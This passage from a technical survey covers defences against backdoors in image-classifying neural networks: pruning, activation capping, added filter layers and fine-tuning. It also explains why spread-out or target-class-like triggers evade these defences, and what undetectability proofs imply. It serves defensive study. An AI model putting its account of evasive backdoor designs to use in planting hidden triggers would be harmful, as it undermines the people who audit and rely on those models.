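Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1, and *k* = 20 makes the rise steep. At the extremes, the equations give these values, rounded to three decimals:

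| Channel | Mask | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0, *a* = 1 (clean task) | 1 | 0 |
| *s* = 0, *a* = 0 (backdoor) | 0 | 1 |
| *s* = 1, any *a* (shared) | 1 | 1 |

Two loss functions compare the class probabilities *u* and *v* from two versions of the network:

Agree(*u*, *v*) = −log(Σ *u*꜀ · *v*꜀)

Disagree(*u*, *v*) = −log(1 − Σ *u*꜀ · *v*꜀)

The sum runs over the classes *c*. If both versions give 0.9 to the same class and 0.1 to another, the sum is 0.82, Agree is 0.20 and Disagree is 1.71. Minimising Agree makes the two versions' answers more similar, and minimising Disagree makes them less similar.

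Let *p* be the original network's probabilities for a clean image, *p*ₘ those of the network with the mask and *p*ᵢ those with the inverse. Let *q*, *q*ₘ and *q*ᵢ be the corresponding outputs for the same image after a perturbation. Training starts with clean images only and minimises

Agree(*p*ₘ, *p*) + Disagree(*p*ᵢ, *p*) + penalty on *s*

The masked network should still classify clean images as before, while the inverse should fail on them. The method then alternates between two problems.

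**Inner problem.** For each clean image, find a perturbation that minimises

Disagree(*q*, *p*) + Agree(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

The perturbation must change the original network's answer, and the inverse network must give the same new answer. The inverse network lacks the neurons specific to the clean task, so the perturbation has to work through shared and backdoor neurons. This makes it a more targeted guess at the trigger than a perturbation that only causes errors.

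**Outer problem.** Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust *a* and *s* to minimise

Agree(*p*ₘ, *p*) + Agree(*q*ₘ, *p*) + Disagree(*q*ᵢ, *p*) + Agree(*q*, *q*ᵢ) + Disagree(*p*ᵢ, *p*) + penalty on *s*

The second term repairs the network by requiring the masked version to give the same answer for the perturbed image as the original network gave before the perturbation. The third and fourth terms require the inverse to remain fooled, and the others preserve the conditions from the start of training.

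The penalty is λ times the average of *s*, and its stated purpose is to prevent excessive pruning. As printed, the formula would do the opposite, because it pulls *s* towards 0 and so makes more channels eligible for pruning. The experimental results fit the stated purpose better than they fit the formula. With a larger λ, IMS usually reduced accuracy less but left more of the backdoor, as one would expect if it pruned less.

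The guess at the trigger appears to work as intended. In most tests, the perturbations pushed images into the target class more often than chance, and the more often they did, the lower the attack success rate after pruning. In the IMS paper's own comparison, the method also suppressed backdoors more effectively than six earlier pruning methods.

However, its success can depend heavily on λ. On a traffic-sign network with an input-aware backdoor, attack success after the repair was 1.1% with the default λ of 10 but 52.1% with λ = 15. The relative loss of clean accuracy was similar, at 4.7% and 5.6%, so a defender would have had little warning that the second repair had failed. BadNets also survived on ImageNette, a small subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, where its success rate was still 63% with 100 clean images per class and 90% with ten. The paper describes the ImageNette results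 as close to those on other datasets, which is true of the two other attacks in that test but not of BadNets.

### Capping a neuron's output

A defender can also leave every neuron in place and limit how strongly it responds:

capped output = min(*h*, cap)

Capping a neuron's activation suits a backdoor that pushes a shared neuron beyond its normal range, as in network 2 of the toy example. On the two clean images, *h*2 never exceeds 2, but the trigger raises it to 4. The table shows the logits for A and B with and without a cap of 2 on *h*2.

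| Image | Network 2 | *h*2 capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A | 2.5, 0.5: A | 2.5, 0.5: A |
| Clean B | 0.5, 2: B | 0.5, 2: B |
| A with trigger | 2.5, 4: **B** | 2.5, 2: A |

The cap repairs the network without changing the clean logits, which neither pruning nor halving *h*2 could do. The defender can choose this cap using only clean images. In network 1, the same rule would cap *h*3 at 0, which amounts to pruning it.

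Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, argue that backdoors tend to cause unusually large responses because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. In a linear model that classifies all its training images by a margin of at least τ, the logit of the labelled class exceeds every other logit by at least τ. The true class therefore leads the target class by at least τ without the trigger, and the target class leads by at least τ with it, so the trigger must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 2τ. In network 2, class A leads by 2 on the clean image and class B leads by 1.5 on the triggered one, a shift of 3.5. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) extends the argument to deep networks, but only as an approximation.

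The original method looks for the smallest caps that preserve clean accuracy. It minimises

average of (capped logit − original logit)² + λ · Σ ‖caps in layer *l*‖

over all the caps, with one cap per channel. The average covers all classes and the defender's clean images, and the sum covers the layers. The method adjusts λ automatically to keep accuracy on the clean images above a limit such as 95%. No weight changes.

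With 20 clean images per class on CIFAR-10, capping reduced attack success to between 1.8% and 12.2% for four kinds of trigger, each tested with one source class and with several. With 500 images per class, attack success was at most 2.4%. Fine-Pruning, also with 500 images per class, left attack success between 61% and 90% on the same backdoors.

The fifth trigger, a faint chessboard pattern across the whole picture, still succeeded more than 99% of the time after capping with 20 images per class. It raised the neurons' outputs only slightly above their clean range, so no cap could block it without also affecting clean images. Capping also cannot stop a trigger that works by suppressing neurons, because a cap only sets an upper limit on their outputs. If a trigger lowered *h*1 from 2.5 to 0.3 on a class-A image, class B would win by 0.5 to 0.3.

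Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, replace the penalty on the caps with one on the network's confidence. For each class, an optimiser searches for the input that the capped network assigns to that class by the largest possible margin, and the objective penalises that margin:

average of (capped logit − original logit)² + λ · average over classes of the largest margin

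The search starts from random pictures and requires no knowledge of the trigger's shape or the target class. Against the chessboard trigger, average attack success fell to 26.2%, compared with 81.8% for the original caps in the same test. The standard deviation was 36.5 points, so the repair worked much better on some networks than on others.

This study also measured recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images given their correct label after the defense. For five other attacks, the improved caps achieved 82% to 86% recovery and 86% to 89% clean accuracy. For the chessboard, recovery averaged only 52.1%. Fine-Pruning achieved 10.9% recovery for BadNets but 86.0% for the input-aware attack, where it did slightly better than capping.

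Wang and colleagues also run the original and capped networks side by side. Capping should reduce the margin much more on triggered images than on clean ones, so an unusually large reduction indicates a triggered input. The system can then reject the input or use the capped network's answer, excluding the class the original network chose. This reduced attack success for the chessboard trigger to 0.45% and raised recovery to 67.4%.

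Capping corrects only outputs that are too high. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) observes that a trigger shifts a layer's outputs in a similar direction on different images. It proposes transforming each neuron's output to reverse this shift, so that the outputs on triggered images match those on clean ones.

### Adding a layer that filters the trigger

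*Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) adds one layer to the network and leaves the existing layers unchanged. The new layer is meant to block the trigger's contribution to the signal and let the rest of the image through. It is named after the optical filter that lets through only light waves with a particular orientation.

The polarizer is a 1 by 1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. At each position in the picture, every output channel of the convolution is a weighted sum of all the input channels. A mask can only scale each channel separately, so it is a special case of this layer. The polarizer can also subtract one channel from another, so it can remove a combination of channels while keeping each of them in use. This requires more parameters. For 512 channels, a mask has 512 values, but the convolution has 512 · 512 = 262,144 weights.

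The layer starts out passing its input through unchanged. Training it involves a guess at both the target class and the trigger. For each clean image *x* with label *y*, the guessed target *y*′ is the wrong class to which the network currently gives the highest probability. The guessed trigger δ is a small perturbation, of limited size, that pushes the image towards *y*′. The layer's weights then change to reduce three losses, where *P* is the probability the network assigns to a class:

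- clean loss = −log *P*(*y* | *x*)
- attack loss = −log(1 − *P*(*y*′ | *x* + δ))
- recovery loss = −log *P*(*y* | *x* + δ) − log(1 − highest *P* of any wrong class on *x* + δ)

The clean loss has a weight of 1, and the other two losses have weights of 0.4. The method makes new guesses after each update because the changed layer may have a different weak point. The recovery loss measures error against the correct labels of perturbed images, so minimizing it directly optimizes for recovery accuracy rather than only steering images away from the target class.

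Zhu and colleagues report that the polarizer removed backdoors from several architectures using little clean data. But in later experiments for *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that when the polarizer guesses the target class wrong, the backdoor can remain or the attack success rate can fluctuate during training.

Their remedy uses the backdoored network's prediction. When an attack succeeds, the network outputs the target class, so the defender does not have to guess it. In the simplest version, the defender trains one polarizer layer for each class. The unmodified network first classifies the input, and its prediction determines which polarizer filters the signal for the final classification. If the network classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, the signal passes through the polarizer trained to block false speed-limit signals.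 Because a network for Tiny ImageNet would need 200 such layers, Zhu and colleagues also propose two versions with a single layer that receives the predicted class as an additional input.

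## Backdoors that pruning misses

Each of the defences described so far removed some backdoors and left others working. Pruning relies on four assumptions: few neurons carry the backdoor, the main task does not need them, a defender can recognise them without the trigger, and the network still works after she deletes them. A better way of scoring neurons would help if the defender has deleted the wrong ones, but no scoring method helps if the network depends on the neurons that carry the backdoor.

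### Which backdoors survive

Xu and colleagues ran four pruning defences on the same ResNet-18 networks, trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence, in percent. Before any defence, every attack in the table succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images. AdvDoor uses the same faint trigger as Grond, which spreads its backdoor over many neurons.

| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Average |
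|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-aware | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| WaNet | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| DFBA | 0.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| BadNets | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 33.9 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 | 39.7 |
| AdvDoor | 98.7 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| Adap-Blend | 95.5 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 66.1 |
| Narcissus | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 |
| Grond | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 | 91.7 |

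None of the four defences removed every backdoor. All four removed WaNet, whose distortion is hard to see, but the plain white square of BadNets survived Fine-Pruning, and it survived CLP about half the time. Results for a single attack also varied widely between defences. Adap-Blend's average of 66.1% comes from three failures and one success. The study reports one figure per test and no measure of variation, so small gaps between attacks are weak evidence of a real difference.

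### Why a hidden trigger can be easy to prune

The less a trigger changes the image, the more the network must amplify that change to alter its prediction. Suppose the trigger must shift the difference between two logits by 4. If it changes the input by 8 units, the network only has to pass on half of that change. If it changes the input by half a unit, the network has to amplify the change eightfold. The neurons that supply this amplification are easier to detect with CLP, which targets sensitive channels, and ANP, which targets neurons vulnerable to small perturbations.

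Xu and colleagues conjecture that attacks with small input changes need more influential features for this reason. Two of their experiments support this. In one, they used clean images to separate features that support correct answers from features that raise the loss. The harmful features were much more prominent for WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp, which slightly rounds off an image's colours, than for AdvDoor, Narcissus, Adap-Blend or Grond.

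In the other experiment, they spread the backdoors of existing attacks over more neurons and then applied ANP. Attack success after the defence rose most for BadNets, Blended, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. It rose only a little for WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp, as one would expect if those three need a few strong neurons.

Faintness cannot fully explain which backdoors pruning misses, however. The input-aware trigger is visible and still easy to prune, while the Narcissus trigger is faint and hard to prune. It seems to matter more whether the network has to learn something new to respond to the trigger.

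### Triggers that resemble the target class

Narcissus uses a trigger that contains features of the target class, which was birds in these tests. A network that recognises birds already has neurons that push an image towards that class. If the trigger excites those neurons, training need not create a separate detector for it.

This would explain why Narcissus kept a success rate of 94% or more against three of the four defences. Clean birds activate the neurons, so Fine-Pruning keeps them. The neurons need not be unusually sensitive, so CLP finds no outlier. They also help to classify birds correctly, so RNP may preserve them when it restores clean accuracy. ANP halved the success rate to 49.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 89.8%. Xu and colleagues did not trace the attack neuron by neuron, so other explanations could also fit the results.

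Adap-Blend escapes recognition in a different way, by keeping the correct labels on some of its triggered training images, so the network cannot learn that the trigger always indicates the target class. CLP lowered its attack success only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Pruning seems to miss these backdoors because it fails to identify the right neurons to remove. Xu and colleagues pruned networks using knowledge of the trigger and concluded that deleting prominent neurons can mitigate all their baseline attacks. Removable neurons therefore seem to exist even for Narcissus and Adap-Blend, but the practical scores rank other neurons above them. A better score could in principle repair these networks.

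### Backdoors spread over many neurons

The Grond attack is a counterexample to the claim that few neurons carry the backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested it against the four pruning defences at three poisoning rates. Its average success rate after pruning was 86.6% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, 92.6% with 1% and 91.7% with 5%. The lowest of the twelve individual results was 84.0%. Clean accuracy fell by only about one point on average, so the pruned networks appeared to work normally.

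CLP changed a few neurons that were relevant to the backdoor in a BadNets network, but it could not find such neurons in a Grond network.

The researchers also tried to disrupt Grond by adding random noise to the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. As the noise grew, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, but attack success rose from 98.0% to 99.7%. A defender therefore cannot rely on untargeted damage to disable the backdoor while keeping the network useful.

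Even pruning with knowledge of the trigger lowered clean accuracy, so Grond also contradicts the claim that the main task does not need the backdoor's neurons. The two claims tend to fail together because a network has a limited number of neurons, and a backdoor that occupies many of them will probably occupy some that the main task uses.

### Backdoors that share neurons with the main task

In the 2018 pruning-aware attack, the attacker made clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Veldanda and Garg's *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* found that this overlap can also occur without the attacker planning it. They trained backdoored networks under a range of ordinary settings, including different learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights, and some had backdoor neurons that clean inputs also activated.

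One attack used a sunglasses trigger for face recognition, as the 2018 paper had. Fine-Pruning had reduced the 2018 attack's success rate to zero, but in the retrained network it lowered the rate only from 100.0% to 96.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.2%. The researchers searched for settings that made the attacks effective, so the result shows that harmless-looking settings can entangle a backdoor with the main task, but not how often this happens.

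Nine backdoors were tested, on digits, small photographs, traffic signs and faces. Fine-Pruning removed only one, even under a generous standard that counted a backdoor as removed if its attack success rate fell below 20%. That one was an attack on handwritten digits that left the labels unchanged. Fine-Pruning had no effect on a backdoor triggered by a yellow triangle and a red square appearing together, which still worked 99.6% of the time.

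Correctly labelled poison may also encourage sharing, as the results for spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* suggest. Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by four points did not change attack success in three of the tested combinations of dataset and network, and reduced it by at most 28 points in the others. The paper attributes the two largest drops, of 25 and 28 points, to differences between training runs. Their standard errors were 14 and 27 points respectively, so chance is a good explanation for the 28-point drop but a weaker one for the 25-point drop, which is nearly two standard errors from zero. The test also left out the fine-tuning half of Fine-Pruning.

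### Networks that break before the backdoor does

Pruning can damage the network even when it removes the backdoor. RNP was the only one of the four defences to remove Adap-Blend, reducing its attack success rate to 1.6%. But clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%, and few users would accept a network that makes about three times as many errors. Xu and colleagues did not report recovery accuracy, the share of triggered images that the repaired network classified correctly.

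The problem is more extreme in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. Dunnett and colleagues varied the share of pruned neurons from 10% to 90% and found no setting that both weakened the backdoor and kept the detector usable. In three types of detector, attack success fell below 50% only after they had pruned more than 50%, 60% or 70% of the neurons, depending on the type. By then ordinary detection had deteriorated severely, and the attack failed because pruning had damaged the whole detector.

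Pruning more neurons steadily raised the success rate of attacks that make an object disappear from the detector's output, because a damaged detector misses objects even without an attack. The attack success rate can therefore mislead when pruning badly damages a model. The rate falls if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, which looks like a repair, and rises if the attacker wants no answer, which looks like a stronger attack.

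### Results that do not carry over

A defence that works on one dataset can fail against the same attack on another. Xu and colleagues applied CLP to networks trained on three datasets, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet200 (200 classes from ImageNet). The table shows the attack success rate after CLP, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt |
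|---|---|---|---|
| Bpp | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Blended | 0.5 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| BadNets | 49.0 | 0.5 | 64.9 |
| Input-aware | 0.7 | 14.6 | 84.5 |
| WaNet | 2.1 | 18.1 | 99.8 |
| AdvDoor | 6.1 | 66.4 | 100.0 |
| Narcissus | 97.8 | 97.6 | 86.4 |

After CLP pruning, WaNet's attack success rate was 2.1% on CIFAR-10 but 99.8% on ImageNet200, so the CIFAR-10 result alone would wrongly suggest that CLP reliably removes WaNet. CLP removed BadNets from the traffic-sign network but only halved the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10, so harder datasets do not always favour the attacker.

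The last column differs in both dataset and architecture, because the ImageNet200 network is an InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Other results suggest that each change can matter by itself. AdvDoor's success rate after CLP was ten times as high on traffic signs as on CIFAR-10, though both networks are ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, CLP lowered attack success in an InceptionNeXt only from 96.8% to 96.6%, even though the backdoor was a version of Grond that the researchers had not deliberately spread. The best threshold for CLP differs between architectures, so part of the problem may be a poorly chosen threshold, which a defender would have no way of recognizing.

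Experiments that use the same dataset and architecture can still give opposite results if other details differ. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also tested Fine-Pruning and RNP on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. The table compares the attack success rates (%) after each defence in the two studies.

| Defence and attack | Xu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
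|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning, BadNets | 71.7 | 4.0 |
| Fine-Pruning, Blended | 100.0 | 9.4 |
| RNP, Blended | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| RNP, DFST | 12.7 | 99.9 |

RNP worked against Blended and failed against DFST in one study, while the other study found roughly the opposite. Wu and Wang's earlier results for Fine-Pruning were good on BadNets and poor on Blended, and neither study agrees with them on both attacks.

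The experiments differ in several ways that could account for their different results. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, while Yang and colleagues poisoned 10% and planted their backdoors in networks they had already trained on clean data. The two groups also gave the defender different amounts of clean data. Nobody has isolated which difference matters most. Backdoors produced by the same attack evidently vary enough that Fine-Pruning has no single success rate against BadNets.

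### The stopping problem

Nearly every pruning defence has a setting that determines how much it deletes, such as a number of neurons, a cut-off on the mask values or a distance from the layer's mean. The right value disables the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. The defender can measure that loss but not whether the backdoor still works.

Accuracy is a poor substitute, as the CLP results of Xu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show.

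| Attack | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Attack success after CLP, % |
|---|---|---|
| Adap-Blend | 0.3 | 99.6 |
| Narcissus | 0.4 | 97.8 |
| WaNet | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Blended | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| BadNets | 4.1 | 49.0 |

A defender would see only the middle column and might be most satisfied with the networks that lost 0.3 and 0.4 points, which are the two that CLP failed to repair. A large loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone either. The Blended and BadNets networks both lost 4.1 points, but CLP removed one backdoor and left the other working half the time.

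Defenders usually decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose and prune until they reach that limit. This restricts the damage to the network but doesn't ensure that pruning removes the backdoor. Liu and colleagues, for example, got uneven results using the same 4% limit.

The same defence will also tend to look more effective in a study that allows it to lose more clean accuracy. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) planted a backdoor with many target classes in ImageNet classifiers and let each defence reduce clean accuracy by at most 2%. Fine-Pruning had to delete fewer neurons to stay within this limit. The paper found that the effectiveness of most defences increased linearly with the permitted loss of accuracy.

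Wu and Wang suggest that the defender tune the setting on a backdoor of her own, which lets her measure an actual attack success rate. This helps only if the unknown backdoor resembles hers. On CIFAR-10, a defender who had tested CLP on WaNet would have been satisfied with its setting, but the same setting would have left Narcissus almost untouched.

A defender can prune neurons until a reconstructed trigger stops working. This method fails when the reconstruction is poor, as with the Trojan Square backdoor, or when the defender has no reconstruction. Neural Cleanse, which looks for backdoors by reconstructing triggers, identified only 5 of 20 networks backdoored with the Grond attack when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, and 1 of 20 when they had poisoned 0.5%.

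### Backdoors with many targets, or none

Most experiments use a backdoor with one target class. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, distinguish two alternatives. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's true class, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. In an arbitrary-target attack, the attacker can choose any class when using the backdoor, with a different trigger for each class. They report that their arbitrary-target attack easily bypasses existing defences designed for a single target.

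Methods that look for one suspiciously favoured class are weak against backdoors with several target classes. Fine-Pruning does not rely on finding a target class, but in tests by Veldanda and Garg it only reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits from 95.9% to 57.4%. Having several targets does not make a backdoor immune to pruning, though, since ANP succeeded against the all-target version of the input-aware attack.

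A network can also contain several backdoors, and a defence may remove only some of them. Veldanda and Garg trained a face-recognition network with three triggers, each with its own target person. After Fine-Pruning, the sunglasses trigger never worked, but lipstick still worked 52.4% of the time and coloured eyebrows 82.3%. The researchers gave Neural Cleanse the true targets, and it removed the eyebrow backdoor completely, but the sunglasses trigger still worked 95.7% of the time. Someone who discovered one trigger and checked the repair with it could wrongly conclude that the network was clean.

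Untargeted attacks, such as the road-sign backdoor of 2018, are harder to assess because errors caused by pruning also count as successes for the attacker. Evidence on all these variants is limited. Dunnett and colleagues note in their survey of image recognition that research has concentrated on attacks with a predefined target.

### Backdoors that compression activates

Some backdoors stay inactive until the user compresses the network, for example by pruning it or storing its weights with fewer bits. In one test by Yang and colleagues, the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time before compression and 99.99% of the time after 50% pruning. When Fine-Pruning was applied before the compression, the attack still succeeded 83.0% of the time afterward.

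Their defence, logit-margin repulsion, first makes the network unlearn clean images and takes the class it then favours as the likely target. It next trains the network to keep clean images of all other classes at a safe distance from that class. Finally, it deletes the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the class changed most, and fine-tunes the network. After compression, attack success fell to 1.5%, and clean accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 81.7% without the defence. The method depends on finding one target class, so it may be less suited to backdoors with many target classes.

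### What undetectability proofs imply for scoring rules

The failures above are experimental, and a better score might reverse some of them. Cryptographers have asked whether an attacker can plant a backdoor that no score could reveal. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes two versions of this question. In the black-box version, an auditor can only feed inputs to the network and observe its answers, while in the white-box version she also sees every weight and the training data. The white-box version applies to pruning because pruning scores use the weights.

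The formal definition, which *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) sets out, concerns two random processes. One trains clean networks and the other produces backdoored ones. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test gives almost the same results on both:

| P(test flags a backdoored network) − P(test flags a clean network) | ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A pruning score with a threshold is such a test if the score can be computed efficiently, whether it uses weight statistics, sensitivity bounds or trained masks. If a rule finds outlier neurons in 10% of clean networks and ε is 0.01, it can find them in at most 11% of backdoored networks.

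Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a network can contain a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For tests that can inspect the weights, their proofs rely on standard assumptions about computational hardness and cover only networks with one hidden layer and random weights. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the idea to deep networks and to tests with unlimited computing power. Any such test is at most ε more likely to flag a network with their backdoor than a clean one.

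Their ε is √(*m*/*n*), up to constants and logarithmic factors, for a first layer that compresses *n* numbers into *m*. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 gives about 0.1, so the guarantee is strong only when the compression is severe. The first layer's weights must also be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input considerably while the output hardly moves. This could help someone evade a detector, but it differs from the usual backdoor, which sends every triggered image to one target class.

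No proof of undetectability covers an ordinary ResNet-18 as its owner trained it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) come closest in practice in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They planted backdoors in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer by using directions the network had already learned for telling classes apart. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can distinguish these networks from clean ones. None of five defences, including Fine-Pruning, removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. The explanation for Narcissus is similar, in that a backdoor that relies on what the network has learned anyway adds little structure for a defence to find.

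*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports a similar practical result for three tools that reconstruct triggers. Their average advantage in telling backdoored classifiers from clean reference networks was 0.12, where zero is no better than guessing. The choice of reference matters in such work. Eggen and colleagues object that a proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored network with a clean network with added random noise, rather than with the clean network as trained.

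An attacker who only poisons the training data is also limited in what they can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels. Such a backdoor works only if the training procedure has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too, so reconstructing it cannot be cryptographically hard. This argument does not establish whether a defender can detect or remove the backdoor without such examples, and defenders in the pruning literature have none.

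A backdoor that cannot be detected may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removal without detection to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. The paper starts with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three runs has a 15% chance of failing, so the final result is correct at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions with new values of *u* is almost always right.

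The user never has to find out which inputs are faulty. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that related methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to certain kinds of functions, such as linear functions and polynomials. Nobody knows a similar way to break up the question of whether a picture shows a stop sign.

The proofs rule out a pruning score that reliably marks neurons in backdoored networks of the covered kinds but none in clean networks. They leave open whether some procedure, applied the same way to every network, could disable any backdoor in the network and preserve enough performance on the main task. A defender who used such a procedure would have to accept worse performance on clean networks too, because she could not tell which networks had backdoors.

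## How fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A defender who prunes has to pick out the neurons that carry the backdoor. A defender who fine-tunes does not, because training changes all the weights a little. In plain fine-tuning, she simply continues ordinary training on her clean images:

min over θ of *L*(*x*; θ)

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and *L* is the loss on the clean images *x*. This objective doesn't involve the trigger, so any effect on the backdoor is a side effect.

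### Why clean data can erase a backdoor

The signal from a trigger usually passes through some weights that the network also uses for clean images. When fine-tuning adjusts those weights, it disturbs the network's responses to both clean and triggered images. Errors on clean images raise the loss, so further training corrects them, but nothing corrects the response to the trigger. The backdoor should therefore weaken as the weights move further from their original values.

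A higher learning rate moves the weights further. In Wu and Wang's tests, the higher of two rates weakened the backdoors more on average but also reduced accuracy more. A higher rate damages performance on both the backdoor and the main task, and a small clean dataset may not be enough to restore performance on the main task.

The amount of clean data also matters. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with three different amounts of clean data. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning, in percent.

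| Attack | 500 images | 2,500 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Input-aware | 69.5 | 65.9 | 10.4 |
| Blended | 88.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| SSBA | 94.9 | 90.0 | 65.3 |
| LF | 98.9 | 93.9 | 69.2 |
| Trojan | 99.7 | 35.5 | 99.6 |

More data usually helped, but four of the six backdoors still worked most of the time even after fine-tuning on 5,000 images. Part of the benefit may come from extra training, since each pass through a larger set involves more updates. The Trojan results follow no trend, which suggests that chance can also affect the outcome.

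Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on how much of the training data was poisoned, as Min, Qin and colleagues found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023). With 10% or more of the data poisoned, fine-tuning removed BadNets, Blended and SSBA from a ResNet-18. At 5% or less it generally failed, even at learning rates up to 0.03. When they plotted the outputs of the last hidden layer for the Blended attack, triggered images formed a separate cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with images of the target class at 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning fails when backdoor features and clean features are entangled.

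The poisoning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Blended and SSBA survived in the networks in the table above, where the rate was also 10%. In any case, a defender would not know the rate.

### Moving the classifier away from its old weights

To test whether larger changes to the features would help, Min and colleagues varied which layers they trained. The table shows averages over four attacks, each tested at 1% and 0.5% poisoning.

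| Training | Clean accuracy, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 89.9 |
| Last layer only | 94.4 | 90.9 |
| All layers | 92.6 | 74.4 |
| All layers, after resetting the last to random weights | 93.6 | 52.6 |
| All layers but the last, which stays at random weights | 91.8 | 15.1 |

The last variant worked best against the backdoors. When the final layer is random and fixed, the earlier layers have to learn new features to suit it.

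Feature shift tuning (FST) aims for the same effect at a lower cost in accuracy. It resets the last layer to random weights, then trains the whole network to minimise

*L*(*x*; θ) + α · ⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩

where *w* is the last layer's current weights and *w*₀ is its original ones. The angle brackets mean multiplying each current weight by the original weight in the same position and adding up the products. The sum is large if the two sets of weights point the same way and negative if they point in opposite ways. FST also rescales *w* after every step to the same overall length as *w*₀. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without limit by making *w* ever larger in the opposite direction.

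FST assumes that the backdoor depends on the old match between features and classes, and that relearning this match from clean images leaves the trigger out. It does not assume that few neurons carry the backdoor. The penalty alone cannot ensure that the trigger is left out. Network 1 of the toy example computes logit A as *h*1 and logit B as *h*2 + 3 · *h*3. If *h*1 and *h*3 swapped places, along with their outgoing weights, ⟨*w*, *w*₀⟩ would fall from 11 to 1, but the network would classify every image as before and the backdoor would still work. FST probably succeeds because nothing in the clean images leads training to rebuild the trigger detector in a new place. By the same reasoning, it could fail if the trigger contains features of the target class, as in Narcissus, since training on clean images would restore those features.

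In Min and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FST reduced average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% in ten passes through the data and lowered accuracy by one point. It also reduced the success rate of Adap-Blend from 83.0% to 1.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Min and colleagues did not measure recovery accuracy or test Narcissus.

The right penalty weight, α, varies a lot. Min and colleagues set it to 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for Tiny ImageNet, where they also used a different architecture. Dunnett and colleagues point out that the penalty does not adjust for the size of the last layer.

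### Shaking the largest weights

Zhu and colleagues' method, FT-SAM, addresses the problem that a network already fits the clean data too well for plain fine-tuning to change it much. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even after a small disturbance:

min over θ of max over ε of *L*(*x*; θ + ε)

The disturbance ε has to satisfy a limit that depends on the weights:

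√(Σ (εᵢ / |θᵢ|)²) ≤ ρ

Dividing by |θᵢ| allows larger weights to move further. Each training step has three parts.

1. Compute the gradient *g* of the clean loss.
2. Disturb each weight by εᵢ = ρ · θᵢ² · *g*ᵢ / √(Σ (θⱼ · *g*ⱼ)²), which approximates the worst disturbance allowed.
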